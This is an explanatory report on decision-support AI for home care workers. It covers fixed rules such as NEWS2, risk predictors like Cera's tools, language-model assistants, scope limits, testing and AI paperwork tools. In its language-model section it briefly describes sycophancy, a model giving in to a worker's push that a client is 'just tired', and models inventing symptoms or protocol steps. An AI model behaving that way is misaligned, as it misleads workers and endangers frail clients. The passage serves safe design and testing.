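# Decision-support AI for home care workers: safe scope and required human oversight

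## Home care work and the decisions an AI assistant could advise on

Decision-support AI for home care workers is software that advises them or their managers about a client. The word "assistant" here covers any such software, from a statistical score of fall risk to a chatbot that answers questions. Home care workers are paid to give personal care and practical help in people's own homes. Americans call them home health aides, personal care aides or direct care workers. Most are not nurses and hold no clinical licence. Their clients are often old and frail, and many have dementia.

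In the United States, nearly 3.2 million home care workers support nearly 7.3 million people at home, and the workforce has more than doubled since 2014, according to *Direct Care Workers in the United States* (2025), a compilation of data by the American research and advocacy group PHI. In England, agencies reported 499,279 people receiving regulated home care in December 2025. The true number is higher, because only 84.2% of agencies answered the survey behind the government bulletin *Adult social care provider statistics, England*. Suppliers already sell AI for much of this work. The National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (2026) maps its uses across 40 responsibilities, half of them the worker's and half the agency's, and cautions that there are very few rigorous, independent evaluations of the products.

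### A visit

On a morning visit to an 86-year-old woman with dementia, a home care worker might take a key from a coded box by the door, read the last visitor's notes and help her out of bed. The worker might then help her with washing, dressing, breakfast and her morning tablets. Her care plan, which describes the help she gets at each visit and how to give it, sets most of this in advance. In England, such a visit commonly lasts between 15 minutes and an hour, and a client with high needs may have four a day. American aides more often work a shift of several hours with one client.

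The tasks are much the same in both countries. According to PHI, American workers help with eating, dressing, toileting, bathing and moving about, and home health aides also carry out certain clinical tasks under the remote or occasional supervision of a licensed professional. The National Council on Aging lists routine tasks that include checking heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and temperature, and organising and giving medicines. Managing medicines is complicated because more than four in ten Americans aged 65 and over take five or more prescription drugs, and doctors change the doses.

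Before leaving, the worker logs the time, the tasks completed, what the client ate and drank, which medicines the client took or refused, and anything unusual. Many agencies keep this log in a phone app, while others use a paper folder in the home. The next worker and the manager often have no other record of the visit, and software that relies on the log will be missing whatever the worker left out.

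A home care worker may be the only other person in the house when something looks wrong. *We Are the Dirty Hands* (Green, Ruth and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research to describe aides who often work alone, with limited supervision, in homes not designed for care. In England, the worker normally phones the agency's office or its on-call manager, and may also phone the client's GP, the community nurses, the NHS 111 advice line or, in an emergency, 999. An American aide phones a supervisor at the agency, the family or 911. But PHI estimates that at least 1.5 million American workers are "independent providers", whom clients employ directly through programmes funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. These workers may have no agency supervisor to phone.

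### Training, turnover and continuity

Neither country demands much formal training. United States federal rules require 75 hours of training for home health aides at agencies certified by Medicare, the public insurance for older people. They set no general minimum for personal care aides, so requirements differ from state to state. The article *Putting the Pieces Together* reports that, as a result, training varies widely and credentials rarely transfer. According to PHI, 18% of American home care workers did not finish high school and 23% speak limited English or none, so some may struggle to understand an assistant that gives its advice in written English.

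In England, new workers usually begin with the Care Certificate, a set of induction standards that the employer assesses. Further training is uneven. Dementia Community's *Skills for Care publish ‘The state of the adult social care sector’* reports that 38% of adult social care workers had recorded dementia training in 2025/26, up from 37% a year earlier. The figure counts only training that employers entered in a national database, so it will miss some workers who have been trained.

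Turnover in English adult social care was 23.6% in 2025/26, according to data from Skills for Care, the sector's workforce body, reported by The Care Workers' Charity. That rate covers care homes as well as home care, with 1.59 million filled posts in total. US estimates vary widely. Home Health Care News' *Home Care Aide Turnover Hits 34% Amid Modest Pay Bumps, Smaller Bonuses* (2026) gives 34.11% for home care aides, up from 25.36% in 2019 but below the 36.53% of 2020. WUSF's *New approaches could ease the home care workforce crisis* gives a rate approaching 80%, from a survey by the ICA Group, a non-profit that promotes worker-owned care businesses. In the survey with the lower figure, 99.51% of respondents were Medicare-certified. Many agencies that supply only personal care are not, which may explain part of the gap.

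Staff turnover and the way councils buy care both reduce continuity, meaning how often a client sees the same worker. English councils can commission individual visits from several agencies spread over a large area, and clients may see different carers on different days, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *More familiar carers and less travel under new social care plans*. In late 2026, the department announced a plan to address this by having one or two main agencies serve each neighbourhood. It gives no figure for how many carers a client sees now. The nearest evidence for the United States comes from Geoffrey Gusoff, a health services researcher, who told WUSF that worker-owned cooperatives have half the turnover of traditional agencies and keep their clients twice as long.

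### Frailty, baseline and delirium

Frailty is reduced physical reserve, which means a small illness can cause a large decline. A chest infection that gives a healthy 50-year-old a cough and a fever may show in a frail 90-year-old only as a fall or an uneaten breakfast. Care staff use the term "soft signs" for early changes they can notice without instruments, such as eating less, sleeping more or seeming "not themselves".

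A worker can interpret a soft sign only by comparing it with the client's baseline, which is how that person usually is. Leaving half of lunch is normal for a woman who has done so every day for years, but not for one who always clears her plate. A worker who knows the second woman will wonder why she left food, while a worker on a first visit will write "ate half of lunch" and move on.

Dementia, a lasting and usually slow loss of memory and thinking, makes the comparison harder. Delirium is confusion that comes on over hours or days and is caused by illness or medication, such as an infection, dehydration or a new tablet. It can make a person agitated, or quiet and drowsy, which is easier to overlook. People with dementia are especially prone to delirium, and others easily mistake it for their usual confusion. This mistake is dangerous because delirium may be the only visible sign of an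 illness that needs treatment that day. The most useful clue is how quickly the person changed, which only someone who knows how the client was last week can report.

British clinicians use NEWS2 as a partial substitute for this kind of knowledge. It is a score that adds points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness, and a higher total means the patient needs a faster response. New confusion alone scores three points, the maximum for any single item, but the worker who enters it must still know whether the confusion is new.

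### What a symptom may mean

Formally, a doctor, nurse or paramedic decides what a symptom means, but the home care worker first judges whether there is a symptom to report. For example, a worker who concludes that a client is drowsy at ten in the morning because of a bad night's sleep won't report it to a clinician.

It is hard to establish how often that judgement fails in home care, because workforce statistics cover posts and leavers, not infections that nobody noticed. The Department of Health and Social Care says that familiar carers notice changes sooner, and Jane Townson, chief executive of the Homecare Association, which represents home care agencies, agrees. Neither offers a measurement, and both were arguing for a policy they favour. The claim is still plausible, because a carer needs to know a person's baseline to notice a change from it.

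Better evidence comes from a New York trial led by Madeline Sterling, a primary care doctor at Weill Cornell Medicine, with 102 home health aides who cared for people with heart failure. WUSF reports that a 90-minute online course on the disease improved the aides' knowledge and confidence. Sterling says the first signs that heart failure is out of control are swollen legs and shortness of breath, neither of which is an obscure symptom. The improvement suggests that some aides had been caring for these clients without knowing what to look for. However, the result does not show how many deteriorations the aides missed before the course or caught after it.

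### Whether to escalate, and to whom

Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority or training. The worker first decides whether to tell anyone. An office coordinator or on-call manager then often decides whether the matter can wait, and a clinician decides on treatment only if the concern reaches them. So when a client is breathless, the concern may pass through two people without clinical training before a nurse hears of it, and each of them can understate it or delay passing it on.

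Workers can seek help too late or call for more help than the client needs. A worker may wait too long because the last person she rang was short with her, or because a colleague said that the client "is always like that". Rank also plays a part. Green and colleagues cite research in which hierarchies in health care made people less likely to voice concerns. Another worker, with nobody to ask, may ring for an ambulance over something that a nurse could have settled by phone. The trip can harm a frail person, since a long wait in an emergency department can bring on confusion or a fall.

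Sterling's trial is relevant to this second error. When aides could message their supervisors through a mobile app, they made fewer 911 calls and their patients made fewer visits to emergency rooms, WUSF reports. The most likely explanation is that some of the earlier calls came from aides who had no quicker way to reach a person who could advise them. Fewer calls are an improvement only if the clients did not need an ambulance, and a trial with 102 aides is too small to rule out a rare missed emergency. Because the aides were messaging human supervisors, the trial supports giving aides better access to people, but it does not show whether automated advice would work as well.

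Home care workers have limited access to people who can advise them, for reasons that an app cannot fix. In KFF's *Payment Rates for Medicaid Home Care in 2026*, a survey by an American health policy organisation, every state that answered reported shortages of home care workers. Nursing staff and case managers, whom an aide would want to reach for advice, were among the groups that states named most often. In England, *Flux and fracture*, by the regulator, the Care Quality Commission, describes home care as fragmenting, with a growing number of small agencies entering the market. The Commission's concern is with quality and access in general, but a small agency may well have one manager on call for everything from a lost key to a suspected stroke.

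### How much care to provide

A needs assessment is a formal inquiry into what a person can do unaided and what they need help with. A care package is the amount and kind of care the person is then entitled to, in hours, visits or money. The care plan sets out how the worker should provide that care. For an 86-year-old woman, the assessment might record that she cannot wash or prepare food safely on her own. The package might be three half-hour visits a day, and the plan might specify that she washes at the basin, sitting down, and likes to wash her own face.

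Different people make each of these decisions. In England the local council assesses the client, usually through a social worker or another trained assessor. If the council funds the care, it also sets the package, after applying national eligibility rules and a means test. People who pay for themselves agree their hours with the agency. Under Medicaid, a state agency, or an organisation acting for it, normally assesses the client and authorises the hours. The home care agency does most of the care planning. A manager or senior carer writes the plan with the client and the family, and a nurse contributes if the care includes clinical tasks. The worker who visits every day makes none of these decisions, though her reports may prompt a review.

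*Understanding the adult social care market in England* (Li and Hussein, 2026) reports that councils approved any form of public funding for fewer than half of requests for state-funded social care. This reflects how much people must pay for themselves rather than how often councils make mistakes, since some applicants will have had needs too low or savings too high to qualify. It also shows how much depends on the assessment. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced in September 2026 that personal care for older people would be free in the next Parliament, based on need instead of ability to pay. Under such a scheme, the assessment of need would matter even more.

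A care package that suits the client when it is assessed can also be wrong six months later. The assessor seldom sees the client, and the shortage of case managers in the KFF survey makes prompt review less likely. Green and colleagues describe caregivers who respond to needs outside the formal care plan, often without recognition or pay. But if a worker stays twenty minutes past a half-hour visit every morning and logs only the planned tasks, the record will make half an hour look sufficient. Whoever reviews the package, with or without software, will start from that record.

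### The views on scope

Some people think AI in home care should handle only records and paperwork, and leave every judgement about the client to people. Others would let it raise an alarm when something looks wrong, but never tell a worker that a client is well. Still others want it to advise workers on what a symptom may mean and what to do next. People also disagree about whether software should have any part in setting the hours or money in a client's care package.

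## How the assistants are built

What an assistant can safely do depends partly on how it turns the worker's entry into advice. Suppose a worker visits the 86-year-old woman with dementia on a Tuesday morning. The worker opens the agency's app, ticks "washed with help" and "tablets taken", and types in the notes box: "Ate half her porridge. Sleepy. Took two goes to get out of the chair." The app sends this record to the agency's server.

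A program can compare the ticks with a list or with last week's ticks, but it needs another method to use the note. The supplier may have written fixed rules, trained a risk predictor on old records, or connected the app to a large language model, an AI model that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. One product can use all three methods.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule has the form "if this, then that" and needs no AI. NHS West Hampshire CCG's *RESTORE2 mini*, for example, is a paper checklist from an English health body, worded for care homes. The *RESTORE2 mini home care training pack* adapts it for visits to people's own homes. It has eight prompts:

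- more breathlessness or chestiness
- a change in usual eating or drinking
- a shivery fever
- reduced mobility
- new or increased confusion, agitation, anxiety or pain
- a change in alertness or sleep
- trouble passing urine, or a change in its appearance
- diarrhoea, vomiting or dehydration

Another line covers any worry that the person is not as well as normal. If an app showed these prompts as yes/no buttons, the woman's worker would probably press "yes" for eating, mobility and sleep. After even one "yes", the worker must tell a senior carer, nurse or manager and, if possible, take readings for a NEWS2 score. The version from BNSSG ICB (2022), the NHS body for the Bristol area, includes a script for the call to a nurse, GP, 111 or 999. The worker explains what has happened, what is normal for the person, what she has observed and done, and what she needs the person on the call to do.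 They then agree on the next step.

A single "yes" triggers the action, so the checklist will refer some clients who are well. It misses an unwell client only when every answer is "no", which can easily happen when the worker does not know the client's baseline.

NEWS2 is a more elaborate fixed rule. The Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) sets these bands:

| Reading | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
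|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation, Scale 1 (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Oxygen saturation, Scale 2 (%) | 88–92; 93 or more on air | 86–87; 93–94 on oxygen | 84–85; 95–96 on oxygen | 83 or less; 97 or more on oxygen |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | – | Oxygen | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
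| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | New confusion, or less than alert |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

The program uses one of the two oxygen scales and adds up the points. Scale 2 is for people whose target oxygen range is 88–92%, as in some chronic lung disease. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2)* (2022) allows its use only under a qualified clinician's direction. A reading of 90% on air scores three points on Scale 1 and none on Scale 2, so the program needs a clinician's decision on file about which scale applies before it can score the reading. NEWS2 gives no points for long-standing confusion.

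Each total calls for a set response. The risk levels below come from the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) and the actions from its *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017):

| Total | Risk | Repeat readings | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | At least every 12 hours | Continue routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | Low | At least every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to monitor more often or escalate |
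| 3 in any single reading | Low to medium | At least hourly | The nurse informs the medical team, which reviews the patient |
| 5–6 | Medium | At least hourly | The nurse informs the medical team immediately and requests an urgent assessment |
| 7 or more | High | Continuously | The nurse informs a senior doctor immediately, and a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment |

The college wrote these responses for hospital wards. A home care worker has no registered nurse on site, and she may leave after half an hour, so she cannot repeat the readings every hour. A supplier that puts NEWS2 in a home care app must therefore write new responses, and the app's safety depends on them as much as on calculating the score correctly.

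The worker may also be unable to take the readings. A full score needs a pulse oximeter, a blood pressure cuff and a thermometer, and someone who can count breaths and judge alertness. Even for community nurses, Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust's *Guidelines for Assessing and Escalating the care of a Deteriorating Patient* (2020) starts with a check of whether they have the equipment for a full set of observations. Mersey Care's *NEWS2 National Early Warning Score* describes training in each measurement for NHS staff, but many home care workers will not have had this training. Health Innovation Network's *Spotting the early soft signs of deterioration and sepsis* recommends soft signs especially for staff who cannot take the readings.

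A missing reading can change the risk level. Suppose the woman takes 22 breaths a minute (two points), with oxygen at 94% on air (one), systolic blood pressure of 108 (one), a pulse of 96 (one) and a temperature of 37.4°C (none). She is awake and no more confused than usual. Her total is five, which calls for an urgent assessment. If the worker has no blood pressure cuff and the app counts the blank as zero, the total falls to four and the risk drops from medium to low. A careful supplier would make the app show "at least four, blood pressure missing" or withhold the total. The Royal College of Physicians' *The National Early Warning Score* refers readers to separate guidance on incomplete scores.

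Fixed rules, and formulas that turn assessment answers into care hours, cannot add a symptom that nobody entered, and they give the same result every time for the same entries. But they use only information that has a box on the form, so NEWS2 would make no use of "took two goes to get out of the chair". *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues, 2025) lists the score's reliance on "normal" values among its limitations, since a frail client's usual readings may lie outside them. The full version of the care home tool, *RESTORE2*, partly deals with this by comparing the total with the person's own normal score. However, its advice for a total of zero is "likely stable enough to remain at home", which could reassure a worker about a client whose only symptom is leaving half a bowl of porridge. *NEWS2 score for assessing the patient at risk of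 deterioration*, from the RCGP, the GPs' professional body, recommends using the score to supplement clinical judgement, not replace it.

### Risk predictors

A risk predictor replaces the written rule with a pattern that a computer finds in old records. The best-documented example that relies on home care workers' reports is a French system that later became a product called Presage Care. *Home care aides' observations and machine learning algorithms* (Veyron, Friocourt and colleagues, 2019) describes how it was built.

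The model's inputs, which developers call features, came from 136 home care aides. After each visit, the aides answered 27 questions on a phone, such as whether the client had eaten, seemed tired or had fallen. They could answer "yes", "no" or "do not know". The researchers combined the answers into one value per week and trained the model on how that value changed from week to week. This gives the model a rough baseline for each client.

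The researchers then created the labels, which are the outcomes the model learns to predict. They checked the registers of nearby emergency departments and marked whether each client had gone to one within 7 or 14 days. The model predicts these visits, which are only loosely related to illness. For example, a client whose GP treated her pneumonia at home is labelled negative, while one who went to hospital with a bruise is labelled positive. The choice of label also affects how accurately a model can predict. *Anticipating health and care trajectories from routinely collected social care records*, which used the records of 27,590 adults in Oxfordshire, found hospital admission and death easier to predict than future care needs.

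Veyron and colleagues got their best results from a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees into one score. Each tree sorts clients through a series of splits. The final model used nine of the 27 questions, including those about fever, pain, trouble breathing, falls and sadness, but not those about tiredness or whether the person had eaten. The worker's note about porridge and sleepiness might have had no effect on the woman's score.

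Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert. A lower threshold misses fewer emergencies and produces more false alarms. For the version in use, Belmin, Villani and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world Implementation of an eHealth System Based on Artificial Intelligence*, chose the balance with a standard measure called the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

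TP is the number of alerts followed by an emergency visit, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of emergency visits with no alert beforehand. The formula gives FP and FN the same weight, so an unnecessary phone call to a family counts as much as a missed emergency. Most managers would disagree with that weighting, so choosing the threshold is a judgement about harm that someone should make openly. Norfolk County Council's falls programme chose differently. Its first pilot covered only residents with a predicted risk of 90% or more, according to the Association for Project Management's *How AI driven Norfolk project is transforming patient care*.

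In the French trial, 109 aides recorded 2,656 visits, and the software raised 405 alerts. Each alert went to a coordinating nurse, with recent changes in the client's condition. The nurse phoned the family to check and could then call the client's own nurse or GP. The aides supplied the observations but received no recommendations. They recorded only 56% of their visits in the app.

### Cera's tools

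Cera, an English home care company, has received a great deal of official publicity for its software. An NHS AI Lab case study, published by NHS England, describes an early version called the Concern Predictor. Cera trained it on 68,000 annotated care records to predict falls and hospital admissions. The tool used specific health observations and applied sentiment analysis, which rates language as positive or negative, to the free text of visit logs. A note that a client was "sleepy" might raise her risk score, while "lovely and quiet this morning" might lower it, even though quietness can be a sign of delirium.

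When the tool raised an alert, a regional manager compared it with the worker's written report before deciding what to do. This check can catch false alarms, such as an alert triggered by the word "fell" when the report referred to a fall last year. It can't catch risks the tool missed, because nobody makes the comparison for clients without an alert. The tool analysed records for 450 to 500 people a day and flagged 715 risks between November 2019 and June 2020.

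By March 2025, Cera's software had grown to cover more than two million visits a month and was raising up to 5,000 high-risk alerts a day, according to NHS England's *Nationwide roll out of artificial intelligence tool that predicts falls and viruses* (2025). If comparing each alert with the written reports took five minutes, 5,000 alerts would take more than 400 hours of staff time a day. NHS England says that the alerts go to healthcare professionals but does not say whether anyone makes this comparison.

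Cera now describes separate models for different risks. *Developing and Applying Predictive Models to Identify Patients at Increased Risk* (Heger, Windle and colleagues, 2024) describes one that predicts falls seven days ahead. It uses the client's age, health conditions, medicines and lifestyle, along with the items of a nine-part falls checklist, all taken from care plans, visit reports and electronic medication records. Another model ranks clients by their risk of going into hospital. According to *Halving hospitalisations and keeping people well at home with AI*, by Faculty, the company that developed the model, Cera's nurses use the list to arrange GP phone calls, district nurse visits or medication reviews. Because a ranked list has no fixed threshold, who receives help on a busy day depends on how far down the list the nurses get.

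Cera also built Dynamic Tasks, a tool that advised the worker directly. According to a second NHS England case study, it analysed the previous visit report and the client's recent history, then suggested the "next best actions" for the visit in the worker's app. These ranged from simple tasks, such as checking that the client had taken her medication or looking at a bandage, to more serious ones, such as contacting the GP. After the Tuesday record, the Wednesday worker might have received a prompt to check how much the woman was drinking.

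It is unclear whether Dynamic Tasks is still used under that name. *Impact of Predictive Modelling and Application of Preventative Measures* describes the closest recent equivalent, a falls tool that sends daily alerts to branch staff. High-risk clients then get extra falls-related tasks and a care plan review. The Independent reports that the visiting carer can then make sure the client is hydrated and has walking aids to hand. Cera's newest tools also serve office staff. One of them summarises clinical data to help supervisors spot problems and trends, according to Digital Health's *Cera launches AI agents to automate home care* (2026).

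A risk predictor produces a number, so it cannot give a false explanation of a symptom, and a worker cannot change the number by arguing with it. But it can miss a client whose illness looks different from the cases in its training data, and it can make errors when the agency changes the questions in its app. When a supplier adds suggested actions, as Cera did with Dynamic Tasks, the tool can also recommend the wrong action.

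### Language models

A language model can work with the worker's note as she typed it. The developer first writes standing instructions in plain English, which the software sends to the model with every message. *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen (2026)*, an audit of language models that support dementia caregivers, includes the full text of several sets of these instructions. In one, the researchers instructed the model to restate the caregiver's concern, connect it to known patterns of dementia, explain in plain language what may be happening and suggest one change to the routine. That works well for a question about a client who hides her purse. Given the Tuesday note, however, the model would tend to explain the woman's sleepiness as part of her dementia, when the cause might be a chest infection. The researchers wrote these instructions for an experiment, but a single such sentence in a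 product could skew thousands of answers.

A general language model lacks information about this particular woman, which suppliers can add through retrieval. They divide the care plan and the agency's approved protocols into short passages. When a message arrives, the software searches for the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's input, with an instruction to rely on them. For the Tuesday note, the search might find the agency's protocol for a drowsy client and the phrase "finishes breakfast, stands unaided" in the care plan. The model can then compare the note with her baseline. The comparison may be wrong if nobody has updated the care plan since the spring, and the model may also misread a correctly retrieved passage.

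CareXM, an American company that provides nurse phone lines for home care and hospice agencies, announced such a tool, the Artificial Intelligence Decision Assistant (AIDA), in April 2025. AIDA draws on triage protocols, each agency's own procedures, the current workload of on-call staff and the live conversation with the caller. It gives a triage nurse guidance on assessment and escalation and writes up the call, but the nurse still makes the decision. CareXM does not name the underlying model, and its announcement describes AIDA's design without showing how well it works. A triage nurse would have a good chance of noticing if the software picked the wrong protocol, whereas a home care worker who received the same guidance on her phone would often miss the error.

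A nurse would also want to know when the sleepiness started, whether the woman is drinking, and whether she wakes fully when someone speaks to her, all of which the Tuesday note leaves out. A language model can generate follow-up questions about such details, or the supplier can write the questions in advance and use the model only to phrase them. A fixed list is safer for anything urgent, because a model may leave out a question if the worker's first message sounds calm.

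Some symptoms, such as chest pain or a client who will not wake, need emergency help whatever the other answers are. Clinicians call them red flags. A supplier can check for them in ordinary code that runs before the language model. If the worker taps "cannot wake her", the app skips the model, which might offer another explanation, and displays an instruction to call 999. Typed notes are harder to check because a rule that searches for "unconscious" will miss "can't get any sense out of her". A second AI model could recognise more of these phrases, but it would also make mistakes.

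In a sales demonstration for Cera, the software vendor Lorikeet promises several of these safeguards. Its agent would never give clinical advice, would direct people with urgent symptoms to 999 or NHS 111, and would log safeguarding concerns (possible abuse or neglect) with the right team. Lorikeet does not explain how the agent would do this, which matters because a ban on clinical advice is much stronger if code enforces it than if it is only a line in the model's instructions.

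Instructions alone are a weak safeguard because language models tend to shift their answers towards what the user seems to want, a problem known as sycophancy. If a worker writes "she's probably just tired, isn't she?", the model may decline to give an opinion the first time but agree the third time. Language models can also invent a symptom or a step in a protocol, and they can give different answers to the same note on different days. However, they can use details that have no box on a form, such as a client needing two attempts to get out of a chair.

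When the assistant refuses or finds a red flag, it should hand over to a person. A useful hand-over includes the worker's original words as well as the model's summary, so that the nurse or manager can spot anything the summary left out. The supplier also needs to log the worker's message, the passages the search found, the model version, the advice and what the worker did next. Without that log, an agency investigating a missed illness cannot tell whether the software gave bad advice or the worker ignored good advice.

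### Where software can enforce a limit

The most reliable way to limit an assistant's scope is to control what the software can do. For example, an agency's nurse could approve five messages: call 999, call 111, ring the manager now, tell the next worker, or answer another question. The language model would read the worker's note and select one message, and ordinary code would display it. The model could still select the wrong message, but the worker could not be shown a message that the client was fine, because the nurse had not approved one.

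Similar limits work for the other designs. A supplier can remove the advice attached to a NEWS2 total of zero, or show workers a predictor's alerts but hide its low scores. It can also restrict the assistant's access to the agency's records. An assistant that can read a care package but not change it cannot cut a client's hours, whatever its output. If the assistant drafts a care plan, the software can keep the draft out of use until a named manager approves it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) requires a member of staff to review any such plan for accuracy. Software can enforce the approval step, but it cannot ensure that the manager has checked the plan.

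Free text is much harder to limit. A filter that blocks "she is fine" will let through "that sounds like a bad night's sleep", which is just as reassuring to a worker who is running late. Code also can't control what a worker infers when the app raises no alert. If the app usually raises one when something is wrong, the worker may take a morning without an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Testing before release

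Fixed rules are the easiest to test. With Scale 1 for oxygen, the NEWS2 bands allow 12,000 combinations, and a developer can check all of them in seconds. The developer also needs to test blanks and typing errors, such as a temperature of 3.74. Only a trial with workers can show whether they will enter the right readings.

Developers of a risk predictor keep some records out of training and test the model on them. Veyron and colleagues divided their data by client, so no client appeared in both the training and test data. If they had divided it by visit, the same client could have appeared in both, and the result would have looked better than it was. But their test sample contained only ten emergency visits, too few for a precise result. A model should also work in places other than where its developers built it. CORDIS's *AI-driven decision support for the elderly* describes I-CARE4OLD,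 a European tool for clinicians, whose developers checked its models on data from different countries. They also had 150 professionals in seven countries try the tool. The professionals found it helpful and easy to use, which is encouraging but does not mean that they made better decisions with it.

NHS England gives the accuracy of Cera's falls tool as 97%, while Heger and colleagues, who work for Cera, report that it was 83% accurate and predicted 61% of falls (its recall). Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tool predicts rare events. In Cera's study, clients at moderate or high risk had up to a 6% chance of falling in a given week, so a tool that never raised an alert would be right about them at least 94% of the time. Buyers should ask how many falls the tool misses and how many false alarms it raises.

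Before staff rely on a predictor, an agency can test it by recording its alerts without showing them to anyone. If staff see the alerts, their response changes the test's result. For example, if a nurse acts on an alert and keeps a client out of hospital, that alert counts as a false alarm. Belmin and colleagues acknowledge that passing alerts to care managers could have biased their accuracy figures.

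Language models need a different kind of test, because nobody can list every message that a worker might type. Developers can write realistic cases, ask clinicians to agree on the right response to each, and run every case many times. They should vary the wording to include short, misspelt notes written between visits and the English of workers who speak it as a second language. In some cases, the worker should push for a particular answer. Developers should give under-triage, which means advising a less urgent response than the client needs, its own score, so that a cautious answer about a rash cannot offset a missed stroke.

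*Can the Environment Speak for Itself? (2026)* describes a scoring system used to train a language model that acts as the caregiver of a person with dementia. The model loses two points for claiming certainty without grounds and three for agreeing with a false claim, such as that the patient has already taken a pill. The program adds these penalties to points for good behaviour and keeps the total between zero and eight. That is reasonable for training, where the aim is gradual improvement. In a release test, however, points for a warm, well-phrased reply could offset the penalty for wrongly agreeing that the patient had taken a pill, so an agency would do better to treat that error as an automatic failure.

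After an assistant passes its tests, the supplier may switch to a newer language model, or the agency may rewrite a protocol that the software retrieves. Either change can alter the advice a worker receives for the same note, so the developer should rerun all the test cases before workers use the new version.

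## The view that AI should only handle records and paperwork

The simplest way to stop an assistant from giving a home care worker bad advice is not to let it advise. On this view, AI may transcribe speech, summarise notes, translate and search records, but people make every judgement about the client. The worker who visits the 86-year-old woman with dementia could save a few minutes by dictating her Tuesday note instead of typing it, and she and her manager would still decide whether the woman's sleepiness needed a phone call.

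### The case for the limit

Nurses in long-term care spend up to a third of their working time on documentation, according to *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues, 2026). *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China* quotes a hospital nurse who said, "If AI could really handle those annoying records and forms, I would treasure it." The nurse wanted more time to check on patients and talk with their families.

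Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, made the case at the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* His council found that its children and families staff worked nine hours a week beyond their paid hours and spent about a third of their time on administration. The council couldn't afford more office staff, so it tried Magic Notes, a tool that records and transcribes conversations. Morgan says staff in the pilot team saved up to nine hours a week on average and felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes.

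He calls the tool "a Dictaphone and a typist" and says the council does not use it to analyse what people tell their social workers. A typist does not assess the client, and whoever dictated the note can correct any mistyped words.

Summaries and search also help with care records that are too long to read before a visit, as they can run to decades of notes. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) points to cases of avoidable harm in which workers did not know important details that were already in the record.

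The public also seems willing to accept this use if a human checks the output. The Administrative Fairness Lab at the University of York found that people were quite happy with AI note-taking when there was a human check but strongly disliked it without one, especially in social care.

### What supporters rule out

Few people who praise AI for cutting paperwork would limit it to that. In May 2024, care workers from England, Wales and Scotland met in Oxford and wrote the Careworkers’ Charity's *Careworkers’ guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI*. They hoped AI would reduce their administrative load and insisted that it could not replace them. They told colleagues not to use generative AI at work without their employer's written permission, enter clients' personal data into products such as ChatGPT, or act on a chatbot's information before checking it.

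Their statement allows colleagues to use a chatbot for questions about care, alongside other sources such as the internet, peers and GPs. They also wanted employers to take full responsibility for any harm if the worker had followed procedures correctly. The statement therefore supports cautious use of AI advice as much as it supports a ban.

Ministers use the paperwork argument too. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) quotes the care minister, Alison McGovern, on "endless paperwork". But the department's list of uses includes "identifying gaps in support", which requires comparing what a person needs with what they receive. The department also praises Hey Geraldine, an assistant that advises staff using an experienced occupational therapist's knowledge. Peterborough's council built it, and it has answered more than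 1,200 staff questions.

Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, an official record of how the council uses the software of that name, sets a clearer limit. The software drafts a transcript and summary, which staff review and edit. The council does not use the output for automated decisions, but social workers can still base their own decisions on the summary.

Morgan comes closest to the strict view because he rules out analysis. But he also says that Magic Notes "comes out with actions" when it records a supervision meeting, which is more than a typist would do unless someone had dictated the actions.

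### The Swindon pilot

The most widely quoted evidence for time savings comes from Swindon, in the south-west of England. In 2024, 19 of the council's social workers used Magic Notes in 184 meetings, according to the BBC's *AI software a 'game changer' for social workers*. The Department of Health and Social Care gives these results:

| Measure | Before | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative time | – | 63% lower |
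| Assessment conversation | 1.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Writing up the assessment | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |

The 63% covers time spent compiling assessments and logging case notes, according to Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024). A fall from four hours to one and a half is a 62.5% reduction, so the first and last rows probably describe much the same saving.

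The drop in conversation time, from 90 minutes to 30, is harder to interpret. It runs against supporters' claim that AI gives social workers more time with people. Less note-taking may explain part of the drop, as Morgan says that writing things down used to take up 30–40% of some complex meetings. But cutting 40% from a 90-minute conversation would still leave 54 minutes. The social workers may have become more efficient, or they may have asked fewer questions. A frail client who needs twenty minutes before she admits that she has stopped washing could be worse off with the shorter conversation.

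The pilot's evaluation consisted of baseline studies of time savings and surveys of practitioners, according to Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care*. Neither method shows whether a summary left something out, or whether clients received the right care afterwards. Beam, which sells Magic Notes, calls the evaluation independent in *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers*. A council thinking of buying the tool should ask who carried out the evaluation, how they timed the work before the pilot, and how they chose the 19 social workers.

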